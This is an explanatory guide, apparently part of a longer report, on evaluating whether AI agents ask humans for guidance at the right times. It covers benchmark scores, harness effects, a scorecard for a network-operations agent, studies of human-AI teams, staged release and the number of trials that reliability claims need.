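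The simulated human limits what any of these scores can show. It replies at once, never tires and correctly answers every question it accepts, whereas a real worker can make mistakes, such as telling a robotaxi that a loading school bus is not one. The instructions for every task also have gaps, so the benchmark cannot detect an agent that interrupts people with questions when its instructions are complete. Current agents have this weakness. *Ambig-SWE (2025)* found that models struggle to tell complete software tasks from incomplete ones, although asking questions improved results on the incomplete tasks by up to 74% compared with not interacting. A company's own test should therefore include many cases in which the agent has no need to ask anything.

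### Current scores

Models have improved greatly since April. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are over four points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. These scores appear to be success rates over three attempts, across both kinds of task.

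Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the same list, but its results in the paper average about 24%, so Scale has probably changed how it runs the test. The safest comparison is between scores on the list, where the best is now about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. A success rate also doesn't show how many questions a model asked.

Agents are still worse at asking for guidance than at completing fully specified tasks. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page in October 2026 listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks with complete instructions, while the model has 57.0% on HiL-Bench. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the surrounding software differ, but the gap is so large that those differences probably don't explain all of it.

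### How the surrounding software changes asking

Companies deploy a model inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Dynamics*, ran HiL-Bench tasks in several commercial harnesses and found that the choice of harness could greatly affect the results. With the default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started carrying out its plan, which is when it finds most gaps.

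The researchers then added a separate tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when to use it. Codex rose to 53%, but Claude Code reached only 15%. Codex responded mainly to forceful wording, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it asked no questions, and its questions per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. An instruction that helped in one harness could lower the score in another.

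These models are no longer the newest, and the exact wording probably matters less than the size of the effect. A company that changes its agent's harness or rewrites its instructions should repeat the test, even if the model stays the same. It should also count the extra questions, because nearly five questions per task may be more than one on-call engineer can answer.

Another option is to have a separate part of the system detect missing information. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, did this for coding agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with another part writing the code. The combined system solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and came close to the results of agents with complete instructions. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

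*CONTRA (2026)* presents a later method that scored higher than the one in *Ask or Assume?* when both could ask at most five questions. It also reports that the earlier method often failed to ask necessary questions. The comparison used a different benchmark and four other models, so it doesn't contradict the original gain, but it suggests that separating the two jobs is not enough by itself.

### A scorecard for the network agent

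A company can use HiL-Bench to rule out a weak agent, but the benchmark contains no firewalls or payment systems, so the company also needs to score the agent on incidents from the company's own operations. Suppose the network agent handles 1,000 incidents, and help would have improved the outcome in 100 of them. The agent asks for help 150 times, and 80 of those questions are useful.

| | Help would have improved the outcome | Help would have made no difference | Total |
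|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Agent acted alone | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80/100 = 80%, and precision is 80/150 ≈ 53%. F1 is 2 × 0.80 × 0.533 / (0.80 + 0.533) = 0.64. The missed-request rate, the share of useful questions that the agent did not ask, is 20/100 = 20%.

The agent correctly decided whether to ask for guidance in 910 incidents, or 91%. An agent that never asked would be right in 90%, so it would be a mistake to score the agent by this percentage.

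F1 can also rank agents wrongly because it doesn't include the savings and costs of questions. Suppose a second agent asks 80 questions, 64 of them useful. Its recall is 64%, its precision is 80% and its F1 is 0.71, higher than the first agent's. If each useful question saves $1,000 and each question costs $40, as in the asking rule, the first agent's questions are worth $80,000 − $6,000 = $74,000 and the second agent's are worth $64,000 − $3,200 = $60,800. The second agent is better only if a question costs more than about $229. The company should report dollar value beside F1, separately for each type of action, because missing 20 questions about rollbacks could be disastrous, while missing 20 about restarts is a nuisance.

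The hardest number to obtain is the 20 in the lower left of the table. The agent didn't ask a person for help in those 850 incidents, so the number has to come from later reviews. If engineers review a random sample of 85 and find two cases in which help would have mattered, the best estimate for all 850 is 20, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 70, which would put the missed-request rate between 3% and 47%. Reviewing all the rollbacks and firewall changes, and sampling only the restarts, gives a much better figure for the actions that matter most.

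The scorecard also needs measures that F1 leaves out: calibration for each type of action, the number of correct actions that became incorrect because of a human's reply, the time from question to answer, and what the agent did when no answer came.

### Whether the team beats its better member

A good scorecard shows that the agent's questions are useful if people answer them well. The next test compares the team with the agent alone and the engineer alone, and the team may well perform worse than the better of the two.

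Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two as a team. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* summarises their findings. On average, teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. In a test on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. With images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

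These two cases match the overall pattern, in which teams gained when people were better than the AI and lost when people were worse. Malone suggests that a person who is better at a task is probably also better at judging when to trust the AI. Teams also tended to lose on decisions and did much better at creating content, but only about 10% of the papers covered content creation.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them the person and the AI worked on the same decision. The network agent asks only about selected incidents, and often asks for a fact rather than a second opinion. This should make complementarity more likely, since the engineer contributes something the agent doesn't have. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether it does, so the company has to measure it.

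Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same research in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason for the poor average. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or being told which decisions were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback on outcomes.

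Berger and colleagues measured the gap between the team and its better member in standard deviations. A negative number means the team did worse.

| | No feedback on outcomes | Feedback on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Explanations were associated with worse teamwork when people never learned whether the AI had been right, and possibly with better teamwork when they did. The positive estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with zero, and the estimate of +0.30 is based on 24 results. No study assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback makes explanations more useful, because a person cannot learn when to distrust an agent without seeing it fail.

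Operational work provides this feedback unevenly. An engineer who approves a rollback sees within minutes whether the errors stop, but unreadable records may not be discovered until much later, after her shift. If she refuses a good rollback, she may never find out that it would have worked. The company can send each engineer a short monthly list of her decisions and what happened next, which takes little effort and is worth doing even with weak evidence that it helps.

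Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argue that combining separate judgments can help even when neither party is clearly more accurate. Suppose the engineer and the agent each choose between two diagnoses, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those. The 32% where they disagree are the cases to investigate further. But if both rely on the same misleading graph, their errors are not independent, and agreement is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

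### When the agent is better alone

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients by asking questions and ordering tests step by step. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

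Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네*, a Korean news report, says that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time. Park also reports TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or to several doctors working together. The fair "human alone" baseline is whoever would actually do the work, with their usual tools. A company can easily make its agent look better by choosing a weaker baseline. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the cases were also simulated and that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

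With a gap this large, the company has to ask whether the doctor helps the AI, as well as whether the AI helps the doctor. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would be wrong in about 17. If a doctor reviewed every diagnosis and corrected a third of those errors, about six patients would benefit. But overruling six of the 83 correct diagnoses, or 7%, would cancel the gain. The results on fake hotel reviews suggest that people in this position overrule the AI too often or at the wrong times.

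The doctor may still be needed, because they may know things that no test result contains, such as that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week or would refuse an operation. A better design would have the doctor supply such facts and decide on treatment with the patient, rather than vote on each diagnosis. A trial could compare the AI alone, the AI with a doctor who answers its questions, and the AI with a doctor who can overrule it.

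The same may happen to the network agent. If it becomes better than engineers at diagnosing faults, having them approve each diagnosis could make the service less reliable. The engineers would still know what a release changed and which customers matter most at the time. Where the law requires human oversight, the company cannot remove the human, whatever a trial shows, but it can test which form of oversight does the least harm and catches the most mistakes.

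### From replay to limited release

A company can run its trials in an order that puts customers at risk only after cheaper tests have found most of the problems.

| Stage | What happens | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | The agent receives old incidents and proposes actions | How engineers would respond, or how an untried action would have ended |
| Simulation with real operators | Engineers answer the agent's requests while it runs a copy of the system | How people behave when the consequences are real |
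| Shadow running | The agent receives live data and records proposals, while engineers do the work | What its proposals would have done |
| Limited release | The agent acts on a few services | Rare failures |

When the company replays an incident, it should give the agent only the information that was available at each moment. If the incident file includes the engineer's later note that release 5.2 changed stored data, the agent will have that information from the start. The company should give the note only to the simulated person who answers the agent's questions.

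Simulation is the right stage for comparing the human-agent team with the engineer alone and the agent alone. MIT Sloan recommends randomised experiments across all three. For the network agent, that means randomly assigning incidents to the three conditions and never showing an engineer the same incident twice. The engineers should be those on the rota, including the least experienced, and not the people who built the agent.

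It is also the stage for making things go wrong deliberately:

- **Wrong replies.** The engineer says that stored data has not changed when it has. If the company plants 40 wrong replies among 400, it can count how many the agent acts on, and how many it questions when its own evidence contradicts them. It should also count how often the agent rejects one of the 360 right ones.
- **Absent operators.** Nobody answers, or the answer comes after the deadline. The agent should enter its fallback state on time, check that this state is still safe, and refuse to use an approval that has expired.
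- **Many requests at once.** A shared storage system fails and 30 services ask for help in three minutes. The company measures how long the most urgent request waits, and whether the agent combines questions with the same answer.

A robotaxi company could do the last of these with software alone, by simulating 800 cars reaching dark traffic lights at the same time and counting the requests. Such a test might have revealed the San Francisco backlog before firefighters had to move any cars.

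A test held during the day can't easily reproduce a night call, because an engineer in a test room is more alert than one whose phone has just woken her. If the engineers agree and are properly compensated, the company can run a few exercises at night without announcing the exact time. These may be enough to reveal a request from the agent that a half-asleep engineer can't understand.

Shadow running catches faults that nobody thought to put in the simulator. But the live system follows the engineer's actions, so only the agent's first proposal in each incident is a fair test. After that, the agent is responding to a situation that its own actions might not have led to. When the engineer and the agent differ, the agent isn't necessarily wrong, so the two proposals should be judged by someone who doesn't know which came from whom.

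A limited release should begin with actions that are easy to undo and a written rule for stopping, such as two harmful actions in a month. But a release that is too limited provides very little data. On 5% of its services, the company would see about 15 restarts a month and need 20 months to collect 300. It can start at 5% for a few weeks and then widen the release in steps.

### How many trials a claim needs

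As with the clean rollbacks earlier, an agent that completes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing them all. The table gives the number of trials a company needs to support a stricter or looser claim.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
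|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The network agent makes 300 restarts a month, so a month of live data could support a claim of 1% for restarts. It makes only eight rollbacks a month, so reaching 300 would take more than three years. For rollbacks, the company has to depend on replay and simulation and keep the approval gate in the meantime.

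Trials count towards these totals only if they differ from one another. Running the same fault 300 times shows how consistently the agent handles that fault, but almost nothing about how it handles other faults. Similarly, if three engineers answer 300 requests between them, the company learns a lot about those three, but a fourth may behave quite differently.

The number of versions tested matters too. Suppose a company tests ten versions of its agent on 300 new incidents each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has a 5% chance of finishing its test with no failures, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the company releases that version and reports only its result, the result doesn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The company should compare versions on one set of incidents and keep another set for a single final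 test.

A claim about missed requests needs even more incidents, because only those where help would have mattered count. To show a missed-request rate below 5%, the agent must ask for help in every one of 59 such incidents. If a tenth of all incidents are of this kind, as in the scorecard, the test needs about 590 incidents in total.

Comparing the team with the agent alone also takes more incidents than most companies would expect. If the agent alone resolves 86% of incidents and the team resolves 90%, the company needs about 1,030 incidents for the agent and another 1,030 for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it runs the same incidents through both, about 390 may be enough, provided the team resolves 6% that the agent alone does not and fails to resolve 2% that the agent alone does. A pilot with 40 incidents is too small to detect this difference reliably.

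### What to watch after release

The tests cover one agent, one set of instructions and one group of engineers, all of which will change. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro's advice to begin with a basic workflow, monitor it and refine it based on outcomes and users' feedback. For the network agent, the useful figures are those on the scorecard, recalculated each month from live incidents, plus how often engineers refuse proposals and how long they spend looking at them.

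Each figure needs a threshold that someone sets in advance. If the agent normally fails in 2% of restarts, the company should expect about six failures in a month with 300 restarts. Twelve or more would happen by chance in only about 2% of months, so twelve is a reasonable threshold for investigating. An alert set at eight would go off by chance in about one month in four, and people would soon ignore it.

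Rollbacks are too rare for this, with less than one failure expected in most months. For them, the company should review every failure and every refusal individually.

When an agent makes fewer requests for guidance, it may have learned to find answers in the release notes, or it may have stopped noticing gaps in its knowledge. The count alone can't distinguish the two, so the company has to keep reviewing a sample of the incidents in which the agent acted alone. The planted errors described earlier can show whether the approval rate is rising because the proposals are better or because engineers are checking them less carefully.

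The company should also keep measuring how well engineers work without the agent. Their performance on the ordinary faults they repair alone for practice can serve as a baseline, if the company chooses those faults at random from the ones that are safe to repair slowly. Without a baseline, the company cannot tell whether the team is still better than its members, or whether the engineers are losing skills they will need when the agent fails.

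Whenever the agent gets a new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction, the company should test it again by replaying stored incidents before it acts on live services. Having the incidents stored makes this quick, and the company should add every new failure to them, including the questions the agent should have asked.
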